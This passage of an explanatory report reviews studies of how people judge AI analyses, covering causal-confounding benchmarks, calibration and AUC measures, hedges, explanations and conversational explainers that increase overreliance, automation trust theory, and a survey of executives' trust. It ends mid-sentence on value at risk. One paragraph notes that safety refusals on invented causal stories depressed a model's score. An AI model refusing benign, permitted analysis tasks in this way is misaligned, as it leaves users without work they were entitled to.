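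Leban and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise that no answer was possible, which neither of the previous two tests required. They used invented stories and simulated data, and graded the answers by fixed rules. In one story, farmers decide whether to irrigate partly according to how permeable their soil is, and permeability also affects erosion. Nobody has measured permeability, so the data cannot determine the average effect of irrigation on erosion, and the model should decline to estimate it.

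| Model | Answered when it should have declined, first exam | Answered when it should have declined, harder exam | Declined when it could have answered, harder exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 48% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 31% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 15% | 1% |

(The percentages are shares of the tasks on which the model should have declined or did decline.)

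The first exam had only 16 tasks without a valid answer, which each model attempted three times, and safety refusals affected Claude Fable 5.1's result on it. The harder exam is a better guide because it had 56 such tasks and left out stories that had triggered refusals in a screening run. GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, almost always declined when a task had no valid answer and hardly ever declined when it had one. This is good evidence that a model can avoid confounded answers without being needlessly cautious. But the missing common cause was identified in the stories the agents were given. A hospital's records don't note that living alone affects both calls and readmissions, so an agent would have to think of it unaided.

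An agent that can run experiments doesn't have to rely on such records. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) gave agents a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a clinical ward, whose output had dropped. Each system had about 25 controls, and the agent could run up to 15 experiments to find a repair. In some systems, a confounder made the helpful direction for adjusting a control look harmful. The researchers accepted a repair if it achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the agent gave a broadly correct account of the causes, both checked against the hidden causal model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

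The task is harder than most real ones in one respect, because Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles at random, so ordinary knowledge of greenhouses and wards was unreliable. A simple procedure that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found a working repair nearly as often as the best agent. The correlations were useful for choosing which controls to try, but experiments were needed to find out which ones worked. By the same approach, the hospital would respond to the 12-point gap by assigning calls at random on some wards before hiring nurses for all of them.

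Agents did much better when somebody else had specified the causal question. When models could request data to answer yes-or-no questions about a named effect, nine of 17 got at least 96% right in at least one set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the nine, but under 4% of its repairs were accepted. Across the 12 models in the repair test, only 55% of the repairs that worked came with a correct causal explanation. A manager who saw a poorly explained repair succeed would have good reason to believe the explanation, and might apply it on another ward where it fails.

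## How readers judge accuracy from the wording of an explanation

A manager who cannot check an analysis often has only the assistant's wording to go on when deciding how much to believe it. Words such as "likely" mean very different things to different readers, who also react to an answer's length, its hedges and the reasons it gives. Researchers have tested whether any of these features help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

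### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated or felt confidence matches the frequency of being right. A manager who feels 80% sure of each of 50 answers is well calibrated if 40 of them are right. Discrimination is the ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

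error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a manager rates 100 of an assistant's answers and an analyst later checks them all:

| Manager's confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 25 points | 12.5 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 55% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 5 points | 1.0 |

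The calibration error is 18 points, or 0.18. In this case it is all overconfidence, but the formula counts underconfidence the same way.

Confidence ratings can have a low calibration error without being useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that anyone who always states the overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero. A manager judging 100 answers, 63 of them correct, could say "63%" every time without knowing which 37 were wrong.

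Researchers therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is rated with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The manager's ratings give 63 × 37 = 2,331 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 950 pairs, and the ratings are tied in 841. Counting ties as half, the AUC is (950 + 420.5) / 2,331, or about 0.59.

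### Readers' confidence and the model's

Real readers do about as well as this invented manager. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people and three older language models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers took each model's confidence from the probabilities it computes when generating text, such as the probability of the letter "C" relative to the other options. Participants read the question and the model's explanation without seeing these numbers, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

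Readers given the models' default explanations distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of about 0.6 for all three models, while the models' internal probabilities did so with an AUC of about 0.75 or more. Those probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject judged the answers no better than other readers did.

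Readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were, but this partly depends on how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. They included many on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-4o answered 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment correctly, compared with 85% in a larger sample. A participant who expected 85% would look overconfident for that reason alone. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that measure depends only on how they ranked the answers.

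In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations' length. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Readers trusted longer explanations more, but their AUC was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the shortest, so the extra text did not help them recognise wrong answers.

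The same explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever the model's actual confidence. Readers' confidence followed these words closely. To estimate what would happen if the words matched the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which they happened to match:

| Language model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanation | Readers, matched wording |
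|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The figures for matched wording are a best case, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between the three phrases to give good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the error averaged 0.203 and the AUC averaged 0.649 over all the cut-offs they tried, which is still clearly better than the default explanations.

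Matched wording helped participants in the multiple-choice experiments judge the answers they were given, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A manager who can call in an analyst would gain more from a warning that an answer is doubtful.

### Hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in July 2023, half of them wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") for one group and impersonal ("It's not clear, but…") for the other.

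| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | – | 74.2% |

People without the system, nearly all of whom searched the internet, did at least as well as any group that had it. The system was wrong half the time, which makes this result less surprising.

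Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. Hedges helped because participants were accepting too many answers, and the added doubt made them accept fewer. The benefit would probably disappear with a more accurate system. Among people who saw impersonal hedges, a hedge raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% where the system was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% where the system was right. If the same effects held for a system that is right 95% of the time, a hedge would lower accuracy by about 10 percentage points (0.95 × 11.7 − 0.05 × 15.2).

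The case for hedging with "I'm not sure" rather than "It's not clear" is weak. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters because only the first-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, hedging an answer reduced agreement with it, and the impersonal hedge reduced it by more (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than the first-person one did (from 79.5% to 73.4%).

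The two phrases did lead people to explain the uncertainty differently. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed it to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The second group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A hospital manager who reads "I'm not sure" might therefore try another assistant when the real problem is that the records lack an important variable.

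### Reasons for right and wrong answers

Assistants usually give reasons for their answers, but a language model can write plausible reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o write a paragraph supporting each side of 12 factual questions. They showed 308 people a series of answers, half of them wrong, with or without the supporting paragraph and with or without links to sources.

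| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Acceptance of wrong answers is high throughout because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot.)

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The links were all real, and the pages they led to were mostly accurate. An assistant that has analysed a hospital's records has no such pages to link to. The nearest equivalent is its code or full output, which few managers can read.

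Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers could have found the error by dividing the two figures, which gives a share of about half. People accepted 69.7% of the contradictory answers and 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference.

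Explanations can also raise confidence much more than accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants first saw its answer to a related question, and then also its explanation of that answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

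Hong and Roth count this as a modest gain in understanding, but with about 700 predictions in each round, two points is only about 14 more correct predictions and could well be chance. The explanation always came second, so part of the rise in confidence may come from looking at the question again. Some explanations led people away from a correct prediction. For example, one participant wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

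Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges, and these gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 31 and 15 points. The comparison is inexact because the models could decline to predict. Still, results from language-model judges, such as those on the electricity-forecast narratives, may be a poor guide to how much an explanation helps a person.

### Arguments for and against

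One remedy is to give readers the case against an answer as well as the case for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared this with four alternatives in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited 25 high-school graduates for each condition and showed each participant eight problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, and half were wrong. Participants received 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

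One group saw only the answers. Another saw R1's reasoning trace, the text the model generates before its answer, and a third saw GPT-4o-mini's summary of that trace. Two other groups saw text written by DeepSeek V3. One saw arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments both for and against it.

The study's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It is easy to misread, because it also depends on how many right answers people accepted. The share of wrong answers that people accepted is more informative:

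wrong answers accepted = share of all answers accepted × false trust / share of answers that were wrong.

For the group that saw only answers, this is 0.573 × 0.473 / 0.5 = 54.2%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
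| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' data, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer, although the paper says that traces and one-sided arguments increased it compared with no explanation. People who saw only the answer accepted the fewest right answers, so wrong answers made up a larger share of those they accepted. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept wrong answers more often, and only by about 4 percentage points.

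Readers were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. Compared with a one-sided argument, seeing both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right ones by 6, so it did more than make readers generally suspicious. This is probably because a one-sided argument looks much the same whether the answer is right or wrong, since its author had instructions to defend the answer either way. A reader who sees both sides can compare their strength. In one example where the answer was right, the argument against it mostly listed mistakes someone might make in the calculation. An objection to a wrong answer may instead point to a real error. Palod and colleagues liken the method to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's merits and faults before deciding.

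The study is too small to establish these differences. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers. The gap between no explanation and arguments on both sides is 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 14 points either way. Even the interval for the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments includes zero, and the true intervals are wider because each person made several judgments. On average, people judged 4.8 of the eight answers correctly with arguments on both sides, 4.8 with the full trace and 4.3 with no explanation, while guessing would give 4.

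Users may also prefer the less useful format. In 83% of cases, participants rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the system reached its answer, compared with 72% for arguments on both sides. DeepSeek V3 had written the arguments in both formats without seeing R1's reasoning.

### How well calibrated language models are

Matching an assistant's wording to its confidence helps readers only if that confidence is reliable. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to state the probability that their answers were correct. All 11 now have successors. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

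One test resembles the estimates that decision-makers ask for. Each model received a person's sex and current age, guessed their age at death, and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. The correct probabilities came from American life tables. The models' stated confidence was too high for narrow ranges and too low for wide ones. It averaged 34.2% for guesses within one year, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for guesses within 20 years, when the true probability was 92.0%.

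Reasoning models did much better on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.037, against 0.150 for ordinary chat models. This is some evidence that newer models, most of which reason before they answer, are better calibrated, but later results are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than random guesses with suitably low confidence would.

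A model keeps some ability to tell likely successes from failures even at the limit of what it can do. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least an even chance of resolving, and then try to resolve 87 of them. Its stated chances separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.714, well above what readers achieved from default explanations, though the task was completely different.

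Developers can also try to make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's internal activity to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, and adjusts the stated confidence to match. The method reduced calibration error in every model tested.

Wording an answer to convey the right level of confidence is hard because readers judge confidence from the whole answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore treats a passage's confidence as a spread of probabilities that different readers might infer from it. The paper presents a method for rewriting answers to match a confidence estimate, but calls this kind of calibration "largely unsolved".

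### Questions without an answer key

Researchers can calculate a calibration error or an AUC only if they know which answers were right. The experiments with people therefore used trivia, exam problems, medical facts and a model's own recorded answers. But when a manager asks whether follow-up calls reduce readmissions, nobody can look up the true effect, and the answer depends on assumptions that the records cannot confirm.

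Better calibration could even mislead this manager. The calls had no effect in the invented hospital records, but an assistant could still be 99% sure, and right, that it had calculated the 12-point gap correctly. If its developer had matched its wording to that confidence, it would write "I am sure", and the manager might take this to mean that the calls work.

Researchers could measure how often readers make this mistake by showing them written analyses of simulated data, where the true effect is known, or of observational results that randomised trials later contradicted. Readers would rate their confidence in the causal claim rather than in a fact they could look up. None of the experiments discussed here did that.

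## How conversational assistants change checking and reliance

The wording of an answer affects how confident readers feel, but this matters to the hospital only if it changes what the manager does. With a conversational assistant, a manager who doubts an answer can ask for reasons, try other inputs or ask which factors mattered most. Research on older kinds of automation gives several reasons to doubt that this makes bad advice easier to catch, and in the closest experiment, people who could question a language model resisted bad advice least.

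### Misuse and disuse

Psychologists studied overreliance in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished misuse (overreliance on automation) from disuse (neglect of automation that would have helped). Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

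According to Parasuraman and Riley, how well people monitor a system depends partly on how noticeable the indicators of its state are. An autopilot displays its current mode on a panel. A conversational assistant usually has no similar display for the state of an analysis, so its reply looks much the same whether or not the analysis adjusted for patients' risk at discharge. On this account, people will misuse an assistant unless its replies prominently state such details of the analysis.

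Disuse commonly results from false alarms, which become frequent when designers ignore how rare the problem is. Suppose confounding seriously affects one in ten of an assistant's answers, and the assistant warns about 90% of those answers and 30% of the sound ones. Then 100 answers produce

0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 9 + 27 = 36 warnings,

of which only nine are justified. A manager who finds that three warnings in four are groundless will probably stop reading them.

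Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for automating tasks without regard for how the people involved will then perform. People are left with whatever tasks were not automated. If an assistant chooses, runs and describes the analysis, the manager's remaining task is to approve it, which may require more statistical knowledge than any other step.

### Trust that matches capability

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People use trust as a guide when they cannot fully understand a system. Trust should match what the system can do, and not only on average. It should rise and fall with capability, just as a reader should be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and it should be specific to particular functions. For example, a manager could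 reasonably trust an assistant to count last month's readmissions but trust it much less to explain why they fell.

In simulated factories, people learned to trust specific functions, and a fault in one automatic controller did not lower their trust in similar but independent ones. An assistant, however, answers every kind of question in the same window and style. The theory therefore predicts that a manager who sees it count correctly will trust its causal claims more.

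People can base their trust in a system on its past performance, an understanding of its process, or knowledge of its purpose. A hospital manager can learn little about an assistant's performance, because once the hospital extends the calls, nobody can see what readmissions would have been without them. If the manager asks about the process, the same language model writes the reply. The vendor describes the purpose, but probably in general terms.

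Without better information, people often judge by appearances. Lee and See cite an online survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as fast responses and photographs of the organisation. They warned in 2004 that designing a computer as a conversational partner could lead people to attribute human characteristics to it and trust it inappropriately. They advised designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust.

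### Attention and complacency

Complacency is checking an automated system less closely than its failures warrant. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias by how people direct their attention. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who monitored reliable automation alongside other work often missed its failures, while people whose only task was monitoring detected almost all of them. Experienced pilots were no better at combining the tasks.

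On this account, a manager who reads the assistant's reply between two meetings will check it less thoroughly than an analyst whose job is to check it. Composing questions and reading replies also takes time and attention away from the records.

The word "complacency" implies a fault, but Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the behaviour often results from complex decision-making under uncertainty. Checking takes time and effort, so someone who only occasionally checks a reliable system may be acting sensibly, even though they will miss some failures. Judging reliance to be excessive requires knowing how often the advice is right and how well people would do without it.

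### Ten loan applications

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, expected conversation to engage people and make them rely on a model more critically. To test this, they recruited 306 people online, most with no background in machine learning, and asked each to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Each application listed 11 items, such as income, loan amount and credit history.

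Participants first decided alone, which some designers recommend to reduce overreliance. They then saw an underlying model's prediction and could change their answer. He and colleagues had chosen the ten applications so that the model was right on seven. In a pilot, people without the model were right about 60% of the time.

The groups differed in what accompanied the prediction. One group saw no explanation. Another had a dashboard with five kinds:

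- a feature attribution from SHAP
- a chart of how one input affects the model's predictions in general
- the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction
- the model's prediction for an application that the user had edited
- a path through a decision tree

Two groups got the same explanations through a scripted chat with buttons. In one of these groups, the chat steered people towards the three inputs they had said mattered most in their own decision. The last group could type any question to a GPT-4 agent, which chose from the same explanations and wrote up the results in prose.

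| Group | Kept a right answer when the advice was wrong | Wrong advice followed, of 3 | Right advice followed, of 7 | Correct decisions, of 10 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57% | 2.1 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 29% | 2.6 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 2.6 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 52 |
| Scripted chat with steering | 26% | 2.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 45 |
| GPT-4 agent | 11% | 2.8 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 62 |

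The counts of advice followed are not in the paper, but they can be worked out from its averages. Compared with always following the model, rejecting wrong advice gains a correct decision and rejecting right advice loses one. Therefore

share of decisions that rejected wrong advice = (share correct − 0.7 + share that disagreed with the model) / 2.

In the agent group, 63% of final decisions were correct and 11% disagreed with the model. This gives (0.63 − 0.70 + 0.11) / 2 = 0.02, or 0.2 decisions out of ten.

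When the advice was wrong, all four groups with explanations were significantly less likely to keep a correct answer than the group without them. The agent group was also significantly less likely to keep one than the dashboard group, by 18 percentage points (95% interval roughly 5 to 31). He and colleagues report no significant difference between the agent and the scripted chats. Their data are therefore better evidence that explanations increased overreliance than that a language model increased it more than a simpler chat would have.

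The agent group is also the weakest part of the design. He and colleagues added it as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, without random assignment, so its members may have differed from the other participants to begin with. Each percentage in the first column is based on about 100 decisions, because people had initially been right about only around half of the three wrong predictions.

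Still, the result is hard to attribute to people ignoring the explanations. The agent group took almost three times as long as the group without explanations and sent 1,946 messages, about three per application. Some of this activity was compulsory, since everyone in a chat had to view at least two kinds of explanation. But all five kinds described how the model reached its prediction, and none gave independent evidence of whether the prediction was right. A loan officer would have to get that evidence from outside the model, such as by calling the applicant's employer or checking a record of the model's errors on similar applicants. The model's confidence would also have been a poor guide, because it was high for two of the three wrong predictions. Some participants asked the agent whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy.

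Participants had little reason to try hard. They received £4 plus five pence for each correct decision. He and colleagues expected the task to take half an hour, but it took the agent group an hour. Professionals with more at stake might check more carefully, and trials with physicians have examined whether they do. The experiment also used GPT-4, which is several generations old. A newer model's replies might include an unprompted warning that an explanation of a prediction is no evidence that the prediction is correct, but nobody has rerun the experiment to find out.

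### When following advice is reasonable

Overall accuracy ranged from 62% to 67% across groups, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = .059). Every group's average was below the 70% that someone would have got by following the model every time.

In fact, following the model was a good policy for a participant who knew nothing except how often each side was right. Let p be the person's own accuracy and q the model's, and assume that their errors are independent. When the two disagree,

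P(model is right) = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)].

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, this is 0.28 / 0.46, or about 61%. By this standard, the people without explanations showed some disuse, since they rejected 1.7 of the seven correct predictions.

The calculation treats all errors as equally costly, but lenders do not. Suppose the model recommends approving a loan that the loan officer had decided to refuse. Following the model is better only if a bad loan costs less than about 1.6 times (0.28 / 0.18) as much as turning away a good customer. For a lender that loses most of the principal on a default but only the interest on a refused loan, the ratio is well above 1.6.

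Average accuracy is also a poor measure of oversight. The group without explanations and the agent group had nearly the same score, 6.2 and 6.3. But people without explanations rejected an average of 0.9 wrong predictions and 1.7 right ones, compared with 0.2 and 0.9 for people with the agent. The first group therefore caught 30% of the model's mistakes and the second about 7%, which matters to a lender that employs reviewers to catch them. The average becomes even less informative as models improve. With a model that is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer who never disagrees will score 98% without catching any mistakes.

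The people without explanations could hardly tell the model's wrong predictions from its right ones, rejecting 30% of the wrong predictions and 24% of the right ones. They caught more mistakes mainly because they disagreed more often. The agent seems to have removed much of that disagreement without improving people's judgment. A lender would want reviewers who disagree mainly when the model is wrong, and none of the five interfaces produced such reviewers.

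### Why TalkToModel's users did better

Slack and colleagues obtained much more favourable results with TalkToModel, their conversational explainer. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each answered ten multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, five with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard. One question asked whether glucose was more important than age for the model's prediction about a particular patient.

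The healthcare workers answered 86% of the questions with TalkToModel, and 92% of those answers were right. With the dashboard they answered 75%, and 66% of those were right. So they got about 79% of all the questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. All the answers the trained participants gave with TalkToModel were right, compared with 62.5% of those they gave with the dashboard. Both groups were also faster with TalkToModel, and the median time per question across the study was 76 seconds instead of 159.

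The software could compute the answers to these questions, so people were nearly always right to believe TalkToModel. In the loan experiment, people had to decide something about an applicant, and the model was sometimes wrong about that applicant. A conversational interface can therefore be excellent for finding out what a model predicts and still not help people decide whether the prediction is true.

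Slack and colleagues counted correct answers about the model and asked which interface people preferred, while He and colleagues measured whether people abandoned a correct decision. About 78% of the healthcare workers in Slack's study said they felt more confident in their answers with TalkToModel, and their higher accuracy justified that confidence. If a vendor cites a study in which users learned more about a model and felt surer, a hospital still needs to know how often its staff will catch the model's errors.

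Part of TalkToModel's advantage was easier navigation. Almost half of the healthcare workers' errors with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important inputs for individual predictions, which took several steps to answer there. TalkToModel also differed from GPT-4 in that it filled in templates rather than composing its own replies. One trained participant in Slack and colleagues' study said they would almost always rather look at the data themselves than get an answer within seconds. Looking at the data is slower and, on these results, less accurate when a question has a computable answer, but it is the only way for the hospital manager asking about phone calls to discover that healthier patients were more likely to take them.

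### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that explanations caused overreliance through the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named the illusion in 2002, asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and then write out, step by step, how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain.

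A manager who reads that a patient's risk is high "mainly because of earlier admissions" may likewise feel that they understand the prediction. They might discover that they don't if someone asked how the model combines admissions with length of stay, or what it does with a patient who has no recorded history. If an assistant fluently answers every follow-up question, the manager never has to explain the prediction themselves, and so has few chances to notice what they don't understand.

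The loan experiment provides some evidence for this account but did not test it directly. Participants who rated the explanations as more useful were less likely to keep a correct answer when given wrong advice (a correlation of −0.30), and ratings of clarity showed a similar pattern. These correlations may arise because people who generally trust technology both like explanations and follow advice. A direct test would ask participants to explain the model's prediction in their own words, then measure whether they rated their understanding lower and followed wrong advice less often.

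He and colleagues also report that, among the groups with explanations, the agent group understood the inputs worst. They measured this by comparing the three inputs each person named as most important with SHAP's ranking for the model. But participants were naming what had influenced their own decisions, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with how it weighted the inputs would get a low score. The more interesting finding is that the agent group accepted the model's answers as often as any other group, while the inputs they said had influenced them matched SHAP's ranking least, even though they had requested SHAP rankings more often than the people in the scripted chats.

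The paper's tests do not support the claim in its abstract that conversation can improve understanding compared with a dashboard. They showed no significant advantage for conversation on any measure of understanding.

Experts can also fall for the illusion, even without a conversational interface. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study in which 11 AI professionals at Microsoft used charts meant to help them understand a model. They tended to over-trust and misread the charts, and some could not say what the charts displayed. This happened even when the researchers had manipulated the output so that it made no sense. In a follow-up survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals, many were willing to use such charts to decide whether to deploy a model, even though they admitted they did not understand the mathematics.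 Harmanpreet Kaur, one of the researchers, was surprised that people invented stories to explain oddities in the data, stories that a language model can now supply on request.

### Better analysis without more knowledge

A manager who uses an assistant for long enough might learn enough statistics to check it. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, tested this idea over a short period at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned consultants, most of whom reported no coding experience, to 20 minutes of training on either ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, or Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and similar public resources. Each consultant then attempted two of three 90-minute tasks, in coding, statistics and prediction, which the researchers had designed so that ChatGPT could not solve them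 alone.

Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Those who had started with some coding skill did as well on coding and statistics as professional data scientists working without AI, but remained far behind them on prediction.

Afterwards, all participants answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that those who had used it earlier did better. They compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which gives strength only while worn. One session of a few hours is a weak test of learning, and someone who works with an assistant for a year may well learn more. The control group had also been practising, with resources that require more work from the user. Only 487 of the 986 consultants in the trial submitted work, so the comparison could be biased if different kinds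 of people dropped out of the two groups.

The gain in performance is real and valuable, but it makes the quality of an analysis a less reliable sign that its writer understands it. Colleagues who receive a competent regression analysis normally assume that its writer could explain what would make it wrong. A consultant who produced it with ChatGPT may be unable to answer the first question about confounding without going back to the assistant.

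Using ChatGPT did not teach the consultants where it fails, either. After the tasks, they were more overconfident about its abilities than the control group and worse at guessing which problems it could solve. This fits poorly with the idea that people adjust their trust by watching a system perform. In the factory simulations that Lee and See review, a faulty pump soon affected the output, and trust fell. A plausible but mistaken statistical analysis has no such visible effect, so most of what users see may look like success. Current models could do much more of these tasks unaided, so users would have even fewer chances to notice an error.

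### Who says they trust AI more than themselves

Senior people may be the most inclined to defer to AI, or at least to say they do. In August 2026, the research and media company Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work. Peck (2026) reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of employees who manage nobody. With 503 executives in the sample, the two-point gap between executives and managers could easily be chance, but the gap between both groups and other employees is far too large to be.

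Brian Elliott, a co-author of Charter's report, suggests that executives are under pressure to answer many questions quickly, and that AI is better at executive summaries than at the specific problems their staff face. If so, the people who decide on budgets and hiring mostly see AI at its most convincing. But the survey recorded only what people said about their trust, and they may act differently when a decision is important. It also didn't measure the quality of their judgment. An executive who trusts an assistant's arithmetic over their own is probably right to, but one who lets it decide whether the nurses' calls work could give the same survey answer.

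## Cases from finance

Executives relied on summaries they could not check long before language models existed. JPMorgan Chase's losses on credit derivatives in 2012 and the ratings of American mortgage securities before 2008 are unusually well documented, because investigators later established who had known what. Neither case involved a language model, so they are evidence of how a short summary can hide an assumption from the people who rely on it, but not of whether a conversation with one would have made the assumption easier or harder to find.

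### Value at risk at JPMorgan

Banks often summarise the risk of a portfolio as its value at risk (VaR), a loss that the portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. JPMorgan set that share at 5%, so that

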